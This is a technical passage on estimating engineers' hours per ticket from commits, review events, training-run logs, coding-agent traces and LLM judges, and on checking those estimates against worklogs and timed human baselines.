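Expertise is a number between 0 and 1. The system computes the share of each file's code that the developer has updated, then averages these shares, weighted by the number of lines changed in each file. If a developer changes 90 lines in a file where they have updated half the code and 10 lines in a file they have never touched, their expertise is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45.

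The system then fits a linear regression to past work items for which developers reported hours, and uses it to estimate the hours for new ones. It refits the regression from time to time as the project changes. The developer sees the estimate, can correct it, and sends the timesheet to a manager for approval.

The evidence for this approach is thin. IBM's trial covered one software maintenance project and gave preliminary support. The patent application reports no accuracy figures. It also describes timesheets as error-prone and notes that organizational pressures can distort them, yet the regression learns from them. In addition, if developers accept a four-hour estimate because it looks reasonable, those four hours go back into the data as if someone had measured them.

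The regression needs reported hours for at least some tickets, which many teams don't have. Where they exist, the two methods can be combined, because commit gaps are better for estimating how long someone worked on a given day, and the size of the changes can help divide that day between tickets when the order of commits doesn't. If an engineer works all afternoon and commits on one ticket at 16:55 and on another at 17:00, the commit gaps assign nearly the whole afternoon to the first ticket and five minutes to the second. Dividing the afternoon in proportion to the regression estimates would probably be more accurate.

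### How often interruptions happen

Developers often leave tasks unfinished. *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (Shakeri Hossein Abad, Karras and colleagues, 2018) covers 44,515 tasks that 23 developers at a German software company recorded between 2013 and 2017. The developers switched away from 59% of their daily tasks before finishing them and never resumed 29% of those, so they dropped about one task in six for good. If an engineer drops a task without committing anything, a commit-based estimate assigns some of that time to whichever ticket has the next commit.

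In a survey of 132 developers for the same study, the most common reason for switching tasks voluntarily was being blocked (30%), followed by getting sidetracked (23%). Respondents estimated that, on average, 54% of interruptions had an outside cause. The cause matters for estimating hours because it affects whether the switch is recorded. A blocked engineer will often pick up another ticket and commit something on it, so the switch appears in the joint sequence, while 20 minutes spent answering a colleague's question usually leaves no trace in the repository.

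Getting back into a task also takes time. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analyzed editor logs from about 10,000 programming sessions by 85 people, counting a new session after 15 minutes without activity. In a typical day, a programmer had one to three sessions of about 15 minutes, one or two of half an hour, one or two of an hour, and one of two hours. Programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that included editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30%.

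Parnin and Rugaber think that developers spent many of the long delays debugging, so the delays shouldn't be read as pure recovery time. They cite an earlier study of several software companies in which developers typically needed 15 minutes to recover from an interruption and spent an hour a day on interruptions. For estimating hours, it matters little whether a developer spent the half hour before the first edit debugging or remembering, because either is work on the ticket. That work came before any commit, so an opening credit as low as 25 minutes may be too low.

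If the weights represent the hours the team spent, they should include the time engineers take to recover from interruptions. Including that time in a measure of difficulty makes tickets that happened to fall in a busy week look harder than they were.

### What the gap limit does with interruptions

The gap limit mostly hides interruptions. The invented cases below apply a two-hour limit and a two-hour credit to the time between two commits:

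| Work between the commits | Break between the commits | Gap | Time counted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 10 min | 20-minute question from a colleague | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 30 min | 20 min too much |
| 1 h | 45-minute lunch | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 45 min | 45 min too much |
| 1 h | 90-minute meeting | 2 h 30 min | 2 h | 1 h too much |
| 2 h 30 min | None | 2 h 30 min | 2 h | 30 min too little |

A break within the limit counts entirely as work, and in the third row the credit removes only part of the break. The last two rows have the same gap and get the same estimate, although one engineer worked two and a half times as long as the other. Monday's interruption on the bug fix is hidden whether it came before the first commit, inside the opening credit, or after it, inside the 90-minute gap.

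A shorter limit doesn't solve this. Google can use a 10-minute limit because its tools log events all the time, whereas A committed once every 77 minutes of work. The same limit on A's commits would split almost every stretch of continuous work, and all the hours would come from the opening credit.

Short breaks are hard to distinguish from work even in dense logs. In Parnin and Rugaber's data, 98% of the 4.5 million editor events came less than a minute after the previous one. The other 2% represent about 90,000 pauses, and only about 10,000 of those were long enough to end a session. An average session therefore included around eight pauses of between one and 15 minutes, all counted as session time. Engineers surely spent some of these pauses reading or thinking and others taking a break.

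Software can detect task switches more directly. Meyer, Satterfield and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Developers’ Task Switches and Types*, recorded the mouse, keyboard and application use of 25 developers. They watched 12 of them for four hours each and asked the other 13 to report their own switches over several days. A model trained on this data detected switches with 84% accuracy, and its timing was off by less than 1.6 minutes on average. But it only checks for switches when a developer changes applications, so it misses switches between tickets within the editor. It also doesn't identify the new ticket. Like DAT, it needs software on the engineer's computer during the work.

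For past tickets, the calendar is the most useful extra record. The evaluator can subtract any scheduled meeting that falls inside a counted gap. Subtracting it before applying the limit would reduce the third row of the table from 2 hours to 1. Lunch needs a similar correction. In the joint sequence, the 1 h 50 min between A's data-loader commits runs from 11:30 to 13:20 and probably includes lunch, so A's lunch counts toward the data loader rather than the bug fix.

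The remaining interruptions, such as questions and chat messages, may not distort a time-weighted score much. If they inflate every ticket by about the same proportion, they cancel out, as a constant divisor does. They distort the score when they inflate some tickets more than others. An engineer who is on call for urgent problems, or who answers everyone's questions about the training code, will have longer gaps than a colleague who does the same work without those interruptions.

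### Reviewers' hours

The session method left out B's 35 minutes on the bug fix, which can be estimated only from the review events. Much as with commits, the evaluator can remove bot events, group each person's comments and approvals on the same pull request into sessions, add up the gaps between events in each session, and add a credit for the reading before the first comment.

The credit for reviews has to be much smaller than the one for commits. B's two events, the comment on Wednesday and the approval on Thursday, are 30 hours apart, so they form two sessions. A credit of 15 minutes per session gives 30 minutes, close to the actual 35. The two-hour credit used for commits would give 4 hours, almost seven times the actual time.

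Review events also belong in the reviewer's own sequence, but they need an exception to the rule about the time before an event. Suppose B committed on another ticket at 9:00 and 10:40 on Wednesday and left the review comment at 10:00. Under the ordinary rule, the whole hour before the comment would go to the review. It is more sensible to give the review its 15 minutes and B's own ticket the other 85. The total is still 100 minutes, so nothing counts twice.

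The time credited to a review can't exceed the time since the reviewer's previous event or the time since the pull request opened. If someone approves a pull request three minutes after it opens, the review took at most three minutes.

Published figures in minutes per review are hard to find, so it is hard to base the time credited for each review on research. Google has the data to produce such figures, but Jaspan and colleagues, who used more than 200,000 code reviews there to study a certification in C++ and Java style, report their results as percentages. Reviewers spent 4.5% less time on C++ changes whose author had the certification, after adjusting for the size of the change and other factors, and there was no significant difference for Java. Authors with the certification spent about 10% less time responding to comments in both languages.

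One of their findings affects how large the credit should be. When Google began logging when reviewers opened or left the review window, measured review activity rose by about 2 hours per engineer per week, because the earlier logs had missed a good deal of silent reading. An evaluator who has only comments and approvals has even less data, and should expect to miss reviews in which someone read everything and wrote nothing.

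As with commits, the best source for the review credit is probably the team. A few reviewers can time their reviews and note the size of each change, because a single credit for every review also distorts small tickets. At 15 minutes each, two reviews add 8% to A's hours on the bug fix, but one review adds 50% to a hypothetical half-hour documentation update, which the reviewer may well have approved in two minutes. If the AI system would replace only the author, leaving reviewers out of the weights avoids this error.

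## Work the repository does not show: experiments, training runs and AI-written code

Commit-based methods miss any work that doesn't end in a commit, and engineers who train models do a lot of it. Coding agents cause the opposite problem by producing commits while no engineer is working.

### Why machine-learning tickets leave few commits

Suppose a ticket is to test whether a lower learning rate improves a model. The engineer changes one number in a configuration file, starts five training runs, compares the results and writes three sentences in the tracker. The commit history may contain only that one changed line, or nothing if the engineer set the number on the command line instead.

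Much exploratory work happens in notebooks, documents that combine code with its output. Engineers often keep these on their own machines or commit only the final version. They also tend to throw away failed attempts. If a model's loss becomes infinite after nine hours of training, an engineer may try several ideas over two days before finding a one-line fix.

Surveys give a rough idea of how machine-learning practitioners spend their time. *What are the Machine Learning best practices reported by practitioners* (2023) cites a 2022 survey by the software company Anaconda in which data scientists spent 39% of their time preparing and cleaning data and 12% training models. The machine-learning engineers interviewed in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) spent a smaller share of their time on data preparation because data engineers did much of it.

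*A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging* (2024) logged the code that participants in a pilot study wrote for a data-science problem. Most of it modified or plotted data, and participants differed more in these early steps than in the modeling. Much of that early code is the kind people run once and delete.

*Knowledge Activation* (2026) reviews surveys of software developers in general, which put active coding at about 11–16% of working time when they ask about activities in detail. It also cites a figure of over 60%, which counts debugging and refactoring as coding. The surveys are all self-reported, and none of the figures measures the share of hours that leads to a commit. Still, they make it likely that most of the work on many machine-learning tickets is unrecorded.

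### Other records of the same work

Training leaves its own records, often with more reliable times than a ticket's status.

| Record | Human actions it dates | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler log | Submitting or cancelling a job | Automatic restarts and nightly jobs |
| Experiment tracker | Starting a run, editing its notes | One script that starts dozens of runs |
| Notebook history | Starting a session, sometimes running a cell | Sessions left open overnight |
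| Chat threads | Each message | Messages without a ticket key |

A job scheduler, such as Slurm, shares a cluster of machines among its users and logs when someone submitted each job, when the job started and ended, and whether it failed. The submission time is the one to use for estimating when someone was working, because a job may wait in the queue for hours before it starts.

Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases store each run's settings and results, and usually the hash of the commit it ran from. Weights & Biases can also save uncommitted code changes, so it may hold attempts that never reached Git.

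Notebook history is less complete. IPython, the program behind most Python notebooks, records the start and end time of each session but not the time of each command. JupyterLab can record when each cell ran, but only if the user turned that on. Tools like the one in *Enhancing Computational Notebooks with Code+Data Space Versioning* (2025) keep a fuller history, but few old notebooks will have been run with them.

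The evaluator can add the human actions from these records to the engineer's joint sequence of events and then apply the session method as before. A ticket key in the job name, or the run's commit hash, may link an action to a ticket. If neither does, the action stays in the sequence as unassigned work. Runs that start within a minute of each other count as one action.

Suppose an engineer submits a job at 10:00 and it fails at 10:05. They submit it again at 10:50, it fails at 10:58, and a third attempt at 11:40 works. The only commit is one line at 15:00. With a two-hour opening credit, the session method gives the ticket 2 hours from the commit alone. Including the three submissions adds the 1 h 40 min of debugging between 10:00 and 11:40 to the estimate, on top of whatever the engineer did before 10:00.

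Automatic jobs have to be removed from the training logs first. One engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* said that retraining took 3 to 4 hours and that the team started the next job as soon as the last one finished. A log of those jobs would show activity around the clock but almost nothing about how long people worked.

### Separating machine time from human time

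A training run can last for days while its engineer sleeps or works on something else, so researchers who time this kind of work separate the engineer's working time from the run time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of "active human time" to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those using a newer AI model needed about 4.4 active hours to match what people with an older model achieved in eight.

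Waiting can take up most of the elapsed time. In the activity logs that *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) analyzes, from AI agents that train models, waiting for training and submitting models for grading took 76–91% of the elapsed time in one set of six runs. In another set of five, the share was 35–95%, so a fixed percentage would be a poor correction for human engineers too.

A workable rule for one run is:

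1. Treat the submission as an event in the engineer's sequence and count the time before it with the session method.
2. Count the first m minutes of the run as human time, or the whole run if it is shorter, because people usually stay to see whether it crashes.
3. Add v minutes for each later sign that the engineer checked the run, such as a message about its results.
4. Count nothing else until the run ends. If the engineer worked on other tickets in the meantime, that time belongs to those tickets.
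5. When the run ends, go back to the session method, with the end of the run as the previous event.

For a run of length L with n recorded checks, the human time during the run is

H = min(L, m) + n × v

The first section of the invented ticket's history records that A spent 30 minutes watching a test run on Tuesday, but not how long the run took. Suppose the scheduler log shows that A submitted the run at 11:25, that it started at once and ended at 14:25, and that A posted one message about it at 13:00. With m = 20 and v = 5, the rule gives 25 minutes of human time, compared with the 30 minutes A actually spent, and 3 hours of machine time. It would still give 25 minutes of human time for a 14-hour overnight run with one message.

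The effect on the whole ticket depends on the opening credit. This example uses the joint sequence with A's data-loader commits and a credit of 65 minutes, the middle of the 50 to 80 minutes that A worked before the first commits. Without the scheduler log, the estimate for the bug fix is 5 h 20 min, 17% too low. The log adds the 25 minutes between Tuesday's commit and the submission, and 25 minutes of work during the run, for a total of 6 h 10 min against a true 6 h 25 min. Counting all three hours of the run as work would give 8 h 45 min. The 6 h 10 min estimate is close partly because the credit was chosen with A's true hours known, but counting the whole run would add 2 h 35 min with any credit.

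The values of m and v are guesses, and a few engineers could replace them with measured values by noting for a week how often they look at their runs. The rule probably gives too low an estimate for the largest runs, which Chan and colleagues describe as particularly tricky to monitor, with people intervening while the run is in progress. If a team has an on-call schedule for such a run, the shifts are a better record of engineers' time than the scheduler log.

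### What coding agents do to the timestamps

A coding agent is an AI program that edits files, runs tests and makes commits on a person's instructions. Suppose A had given the invented bug fix to a coding agent. A writes the instructions from 14:00 to 14:10, the agent commits at 14:40, 15:30 and 16:20, and A reads the result from 17:00 to 17:30. A has worked for 40 minutes, but the session method, with its two-hour credit, gives 3 h 40 min. That is 5.5 times A's actual effort and a little over half of the 6 h 25 min A needed without the agent, so it is a poor estimate of both.

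Running several agents at once makes this worse. Putting all the commits in one sequence still prevents double counting, but it divides the day by when each agent finished. In a trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) asked developers to record their time on each task, and some said this was hard because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran.

Agents also do a lot of work that never reaches a commit. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, compared five weeks of agent use by 404 JetBrains engineers with their commits. They measured use in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In a week with twice the usual number of commits, an engineer used only about 20% more tokens. Weeks without commits accounted for 4% of all tokens, but a model fitted to the data estimated that up to about two fifths of tokens didn't vary with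 commits. That is an upper bound on the work that never reaches a commit, because it includes the tokens that any use of an agent requires.

Some of this is probably the same exploratory work that machine-learning tickets have always hidden. In a survey of technical staff at JetBrains, respondents had used a coding agent for something other than coding in 89% of their evaluations, most often for data analysis, brainstorming or research. When asked what value the week's tasks had created, 59% named experiments and learning with no tangible result yet. JetBrains makes coding agents, so some of this use may be testing, but the results are still a good reason not to estimate hours from token counts instead of commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th.

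An evaluator can identify tickets with this problem by looking for the agents' signatures, since many agents add a line to the commit message naming themselves as co-author. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) used such traces to find 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories, and all 500 that its researchers checked by hand were correctly identified. *Agentic Much?* (2026) calls the co-author line a robust way to identify commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Neither result shows how many agent commits carry no signature, and an engineer can easily turn the line off or delete it.

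Telling whether an agent wrote an unsigned commit requires other clues. *Agent or Human?* (2026) compared agents' commits with human ones from the same repositories and period. Agents wrote much longer commit messages, with effect sizes between 0.54 and 0.79 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Differences in the code were smaller and depended on the agent. Commit messages in a company's repository may follow a template, which would make message length a weaker clue.

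If the agents' session logs survive, they are a better source than the commits. *SWE-chat* (2026) takes the length of each session and tool call directly from such logs, and one of its tools records at commit time whether the agent or the human wrote each line.

### METR's transcript study

Researchers can also use session logs to estimate how long the work would have taken an unaided engineer. METR tried this in February 2026 with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. For each person and day, it estimated the time spent working with the agent and the time the same work would have taken without AI.

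For the first, it added up the 10-minute windows with at least one typed message, counting each window once however many sessions the person was using. Messages at 10:02 and 10:07 in one session, 10:08 in another and 10:31 in a third make 20 minutes. This handles parallel agents well, but it counts a ten-second prompt as ten minutes and leaves out long stretches of reading without typing. In the invented case above, A typed the instructions in one window. If A's only message during the half hour of review came at 17:28, the method would give 20 minutes instead of 40.

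For the second quantity, GPT-4o summarized the agent's turns but kept the code changes in full. GPT-5 then read the shortened transcript, judged which requests had succeeded, and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the context would need to produce the successful output. Its instructions excluded rejected work, agent setup, trivial bugs the agent had introduced, and requests the person later abandoned. The last exclusion is a problem for research tickets, because an engineer without AI would often have tried and dropped ideas before reaching the result too.

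METR checked the model's estimates against 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated another 8 from the resulting pull requests and issues alone. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83, and the model was typically within a factor of 2 to 3, with occasional larger misses. METR notes that this correlation is higher than the 0.67 for developers and 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). The comparison favors METR's result because Anthropic's correlations are with tracked hours and its model saw only a ticket's title and description, while METR's model read the session and was compared with human estimates.

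Dividing the estimated time without AI by the time spent with it gave time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The person with the largest savings kept an average of 2.32 main agents running on active days, against 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. METR treats these ratios as a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. Among the eight pull requests one staff member estimated, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

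The judge tended to estimate too high, probably for several reasons. It often rated a session as successful when the person had just quit, and it rated each transcript separately, so its estimates didn't account for later sessions that undid or repeated the work. Staff who estimated their own daily savings always gave lower figures than the study's central estimate. The sample covers only seven people using one tool for one month. The method may also count messages written by an agent as typed by a person, although a check of 100 messages from the heaviest user found no obvious errors.

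This bias could distort the relative weights of tickets because it is unlikely to affect them all equally. A ticket that took three failed sessions before a successful one could be counted several times over, unlike a ticket finished in one session.

### Judging pull requests without transcripts

Most teams haven't kept transcripts for old tickets. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, adapted METR's method to work from pull requests alone. It used 7,524 merged pull requests from OpenAI's public Codex repository, dated April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models read each pull request's title, description, commit messages and a sample of its changes. Each estimated the hands-on hours one experienced engineer would need without AI, excluding review delays and time spent waiting for tests, and Epoch used the median of the three estimates.

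Epoch then split each estimate evenly across the days on which the pull request had commits, and added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors:

| Quarter | Contributor-days worth 12 hours or more | Worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 25.1% | 8.2% |

An estimate of how long a day's work would have taken unaided can exceed 24 hours, even though the time actually spent cannot. An evaluator therefore shouldn't cap these estimates using the daily limits that catch errors in commit-based ones.

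The three models ranked pull requests almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The agreement on ranking is encouraging, though the models could share the same mistakes. Letting them reason for longer changed the median estimate by about 10% on 20 test cases, and also giving them the full changes made almost no further difference. Epoch had no true hours to compare with, and it warns that METR's validation doesn't carry over because Epoch's judges saw less. On machine-learning tickets, a judge that reads only the merged change also misses the work that the commit history omits, so it may estimate an hour for a one-line fix that took two days to find. Giving the judge the ticket's discussion and the list of failed runs would probably help.

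### Old tickets or recent ones

The other way to get hours for work done without AI is to use only tickets from before agents were common. The cut-off date depends on the company. At Anthropic, merged code per person was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, according to figures discussed by METR researcher Kwa (2026). At a company like that, a ticket from 2026 is very unlikely to show unaided work.

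Tickets from early 2025 may still be usable. In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June of that year, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Most methods for estimating hours have larger errors than that. Line counts are less reliable, even for tickets from this period. Kwa reports that ten developers in the same trial added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed, so a method that converts lines into hours would overstate how long their tickets took.

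It is difficult to collect new times for work done without AI. In METR's second trial, with 57 developers, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. New measurements would therefore miss the tickets on which an AI system does best.

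A score based on old tickets describes work the team may no longer do. Anthropic's survey of its staff found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, and developers in METR's second trial also said that agents had changed the kinds of task they attempted. A ticket from 2024 may involve libraries that the team has since replaced. If the repository is public, a newer model's training data may include the fix.

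Older tickets seem the better choice for the main score, since their records still reflect human work. The evaluator can find the cut-off by plotting the monthly share of signed agent commits and the merged lines per person, and stopping before either rises. A smaller set of recent tickets, with hours estimated by a language-model judge, can then be used to check whether the AI system does better or worse on current work. Running the same judge on the older tickets first would give the ratio between its hours and those in the team's records, which can be used to put both sets on the same scale. The two scores should stay separate, because a difference between them could come from the work or from the judge.

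## Checking the estimated hours against independent measurements

The estimates so far depend on guessed settings, such as the opening credit for a commit or the minutes an engineer spends watching a training run. To find out how far off the estimates are, an evaluator can compare them with hours measured another way for some of the tickets. These independent hours, called reference times, can come from worklogs, engineers' memories, people paid to redo the work, or expert estimates. All four sources contain errors, which also affect the comparison.

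### Measuring the error

A basic check has four steps:

1. Sort the tickets into bands by estimated hours, for example under 1 hour, 1 to 4, 4 to 16 and over 16, and draw the same number at random from each. A simple random sample would consist mostly of small tickets, although the large ones usually hold most of the hours.
2. Get a reference time for each ticket from someone who hasn't seen the estimate.
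3. Calculate d = ln(estimate / reference) for each ticket. On this log scale, half the reference time and double the reference time are equally wrong (−0.69 and +0.69).
4. Summarize the values of d.

The two main summaries are

bias = exp(mean of d)

error factor = exp(s), where s is the standard deviation of d

A bias of 1.3 means that the estimates are typically 30% too high. An error factor of 2 means that, after correcting for the bias, about two thirds of the estimates lie between half and double the reference time, if the errors are roughly normal on a log scale. A constant bias cancels in a time-weighted score but scattered errors don't, so it helps to report the two separately.

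Many studies report only the share of estimates within some factor k. If that share is 50%, s is about ln(k) / 0.67, and if it is 80%, s is about ln(k) / 1.28. Cognition's estimator came within a factor of 2 about half the time, so its error factor is about 2.8.

The check below is invented. It uses the session method's estimates for the bug fix, the data-loader crash and one documentation update, and adds three more tickets.

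| Invented ticket | Estimate (h) | Reference (h) | Ratio | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation update | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.39 |
| Data-loader crash | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.42 |
| Bug fix (A's hours) | 7.2 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| Learning-rate experiment | 2.0 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −1.50 |
| New evaluation script | 11.0 | 14.0 | 0.8 | −0.24 |
| Data migration | 21.0 | 40.0 | 0.5 | −0.64 |

The bias is 0.93, the error factor is 2.7, and the rank correlation is 0.75. The rank correlation is reduced mainly by the documentation update and the learning-rate experiment, which get the same estimate because each has one commit.

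The estimates add up to 47 hours and the reference times to 72.4, so the total is 35% too low even though the bias, 0.93, is close to 1. The method underestimates the two largest tickets, which account for three quarters of the hours. Since a time-weighted score adds up hours, the evaluator should report the ratio of totals as well as the bias. If the sample has the same number of tickets from each band, the evaluator should reweight both figures, because the bands contain different numbers of tickets overall.

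Checking whether a method underestimates long tickets can easily produce a false trend. Even if the estimates are right on average, some of the longest are too long because of noise, so sorting by estimate makes long tickets look overestimated. Sorting by reference time can do the opposite, because some of the longest reference times are too long. The usual remedy is to plot d against the average of the two log times, where noise alone produces no slope if both sets of times are equally noisy. In the invented check, the ratio of estimate to reference falls by about 30% each time the geometric mean of the two times doubles.

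### How many tickets the check needs

If the true error factor is 2, then s = ln 2 = 0.69. With 30 tickets and exact reference times, the standard error of the mean of d is then 0.69 / √30 = 0.127. The 95% margin is 2.05 times that, or 0.26, and exp(0.26) = 1.30, so the check can measure the bias to within a factor of about 1.3 either way.

For the error factor, the 95% range of s runs from 0.69 × √(29 / 45.7) = 0.55 to 0.69 × √(29 / 16.0) = 0.93, where 45.7 and 16.0 are the chi-squared limits for 30 tickets. The error factor would then come out between 1.7 and 2.5. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

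| Tickets | Margin on the bias | Range of the error factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Factor of 1.64 | 1.6 to 3.5 |
| 30 | Factor of 1.30 | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| 60 | Factor of 1.20 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| 100 | Factor of 1.15 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

Ten tickets are too few to tell a fairly good method from a poor one. Thirty are enough for the overall figures, but comparing short and long tickets takes more. About 60 is a sensible target. Split by length into four bands of 15, they give the evaluator about a 75% chance of detecting a twofold difference in bias between the shortest and longest bands. If the evaluator also uses reference times to choose the opening credit or another setting, the tickets used for that should be in addition to the 60, because a method tends to look more accurate on the tickets used to tune it.

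Errors in the reference times raise these numbers. METR has measured how much people's times differ on the same task, using timed attempts it calls human baselines. In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of single baselines fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's "true" length, which it defines as the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The standard deviation on the log scale is 0.78, an error factor of 2.2.

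If each reference time comes from one such attempt, the two errors combine:

s(observed)² = s(estimate)² + s(reference)² = 0.69² + 0.78² = 1.09

The observed s is 1.04, so a method with a true error factor of 2 appears to have one of 2.8. The evaluator can subtract 0.78² from s² to recover the factor of 2, but the result is less precise. The corrected range is 1.3 to 3.2 with 30 tickets and 1.6 to 2.5 with 100. This means 100 tickets with one baseline each give about the same precision as 30 with exact times.

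### Worklogs

Where engineers logged their hours, the reference times already exist, but their quality depends on how people kept the log. Hochstein, Basili and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Self-reported and Automatic Data to Improve Programming Effort Measurement*, mention industry logs in which one programmer recorded time in minutes and another in days. They conclude that people can't log time more finely than about 15 minutes unless they write down when they started and stopped. This limit hardly matters for the invented bug fix, but an engineer who logs a 20-minute ticket as 15 or 30 minutes is off by 25% or 50%.

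Recording time late causes a different error. Hochstein and colleagues describe an earlier study by Perry and others in which developers filled in a time diary at the end of each day and observers watched them for five days over 12 weeks. On average, developers overestimated their time by only 2.8% a day. However, agreement between diary and observer ranged from 0.58 to 0.95 across developers, and each developer tended to err in the same direction. These tendencies partly cancel in a team's total, but not on single tickets. Forgotten interruptions were a major source of error.

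A work log entry made on Friday for the whole week is probably less accurate than one made the same evening. Jira stores both when the work started and when someone created the entry, so an evaluator can measure the delay and leave out entries made long after the work.

In pilot studies by Hochstein and colleagues, students logged their hours on programming assignments, and the largest errors came from missing and inflated entries. Three students each logged a single one-hour entry, although their computer records showed more than 10 hours of work. Another student logged 44 hours on one assignment and 63 on the next, partly in blocks of 10 and 14 hours, while the median entry was 3.8 hours. The researchers treat very large entries as a warning sign.

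Dropping worklogs because they disagree badly with the commit-based estimates makes the check circular, since the remaining tickets will agree with the estimates whether or not the method works. It is safer to filter on features of the worklog alone, such as late entry, one large block of hours, or a week in which the person's entries add up to far less than a working week. Comparing worklogs with a second person's record also helps. Basili and others compared programmers' reports with forms filled in by their supervisors, and the reports that seemed more reliable also correlated better with the software measures under study.

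### What engineers remember

When there are no worklogs, the evaluator can ask the engineers how long their tickets took. The pilot studies give a rough idea of how far such reports can differ from automatic records. Graduate students at four American universities kept a log of their hours on parallel-programming assignments that needed about ten hours each. The researchers also modified the compiler to log every use and to ask students who had just come back from a break how long they had been working.

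Across 56 comparisons, the automatic measure was on average 3.7 hours lower than the students' own figure, a gap of 26%. The standard deviation of the gap was 11.7 hours, close to the average effort of about 14 hours per assignment. The average gap is therefore a poor predictor of the gap on any one assignment, and the study could not establish which of the two records was wrong.

The researchers had an observer sit beside two programmers and record their working time. The first, a member of the research group, solved a small problem in one session. The second, a professional programmer, worked on a harder problem in six sessions over two weeks.

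| Measure | First programmer | Second programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 2.17 h | 9.05 h |
| Programmer's own log | 2.45 h (+13%) | 8.98 h (−1%) |
| Compiler records and answers about breaks | 2.10 h (−3%) | 8.28 h (−8%) |
| Editing activity | 1.92 h (−12%) | 8.60 h (−5%) |
| All recorded events | Not calculated | 9.08 h (+0.3%) |

The second programmer's log was more accurate, probably because it asked for start and stop times, while the first programmer's asked only for hours per activity. Two people are far too few to establish typical error rates, and both were being watched. Still, a log with start and stop times seems the best source of reference times for a team willing to keep one for a few weeks. It would cover current tickets, though, and the engineers may be using AI agents on those.

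The last row of the table comes from a version of the session method. Hochstein and colleagues added up every gap of 45 minutes or less between recorded events, such as edits, commands, compiles and job submissions, and gave no opening credit. They didn't need one because the second programmer started each session by logging in to a remote machine, which left a timestamp. With compiler events alone, the same rule gave 6.2 hours, about 30% too low. Commits are much rarer than compiles, so an evaluator who has only commits needs the credit.

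The study also suggests a way to combine both kinds of record:

total effort = automatic hours + (1 − k) × reported hours

Here k is the share of the reported hours that the person spent where software could record them. Suppose an engineer remembers spending 10 hours on a ticket, 7 of them at the computer, and the session method gives 6 hours. Then k is 0.7, and the total is 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 9 hours. The total uses the engineer's report only for work that software could not record, such as a discussion at a whiteboard.

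Developers' memory of their hours is probably less reliable when they used AI tools. In METR's first trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, but developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. Their estimate of the ratio of time with AI to time without it was too low by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80). They were asked about the overall effect, so the result doesn't show how well people remember the hours on one ticket. But if they misjudge single tickets in the same way, remembered hours will be too low on tickets where people used AI, compared with the rest, and that error doesn't cancel out.

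### Paying people to redo the work

Timing people as they redo a task avoids relying on memory. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes the best-documented example, METR's human baselines. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity worked in the same environment as the AI systems while METR recorded their screens and audio. METR paid them bonuses for finishing a task and for being faster than others. It dropped failed attempts and those with problems, such as the use of a forbidden AI tool, which left 286 of about 460 attempts. It then took the geometric mean of the remaining times for each task.

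The main weakness is that METR left out failed attempts. A person who gave up on a task after six hours probably needed more than six, so leaving that attempt out makes the task look shorter. METR did this partly because many failures had little to do with the task. The payment scheme rewarded people for guessing, or for giving up early and moving to a task where they expected to earn more. Leaving out failures distorts the estimates most on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. In his reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts into account raises AI systems' time horizons by 28–47%.

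In a January post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) adds that using arithmetic means would raise average times by about 25%, and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it hired. A uniform difference wouldn't affect a time-weighted score, but the advantage of knowing the code is far from uniform. METR had outside contractors redo some issues from one of its own repositories:

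| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor / maintainer | Score of the contractor's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.6 | 0.25 |
| 9-2 (slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

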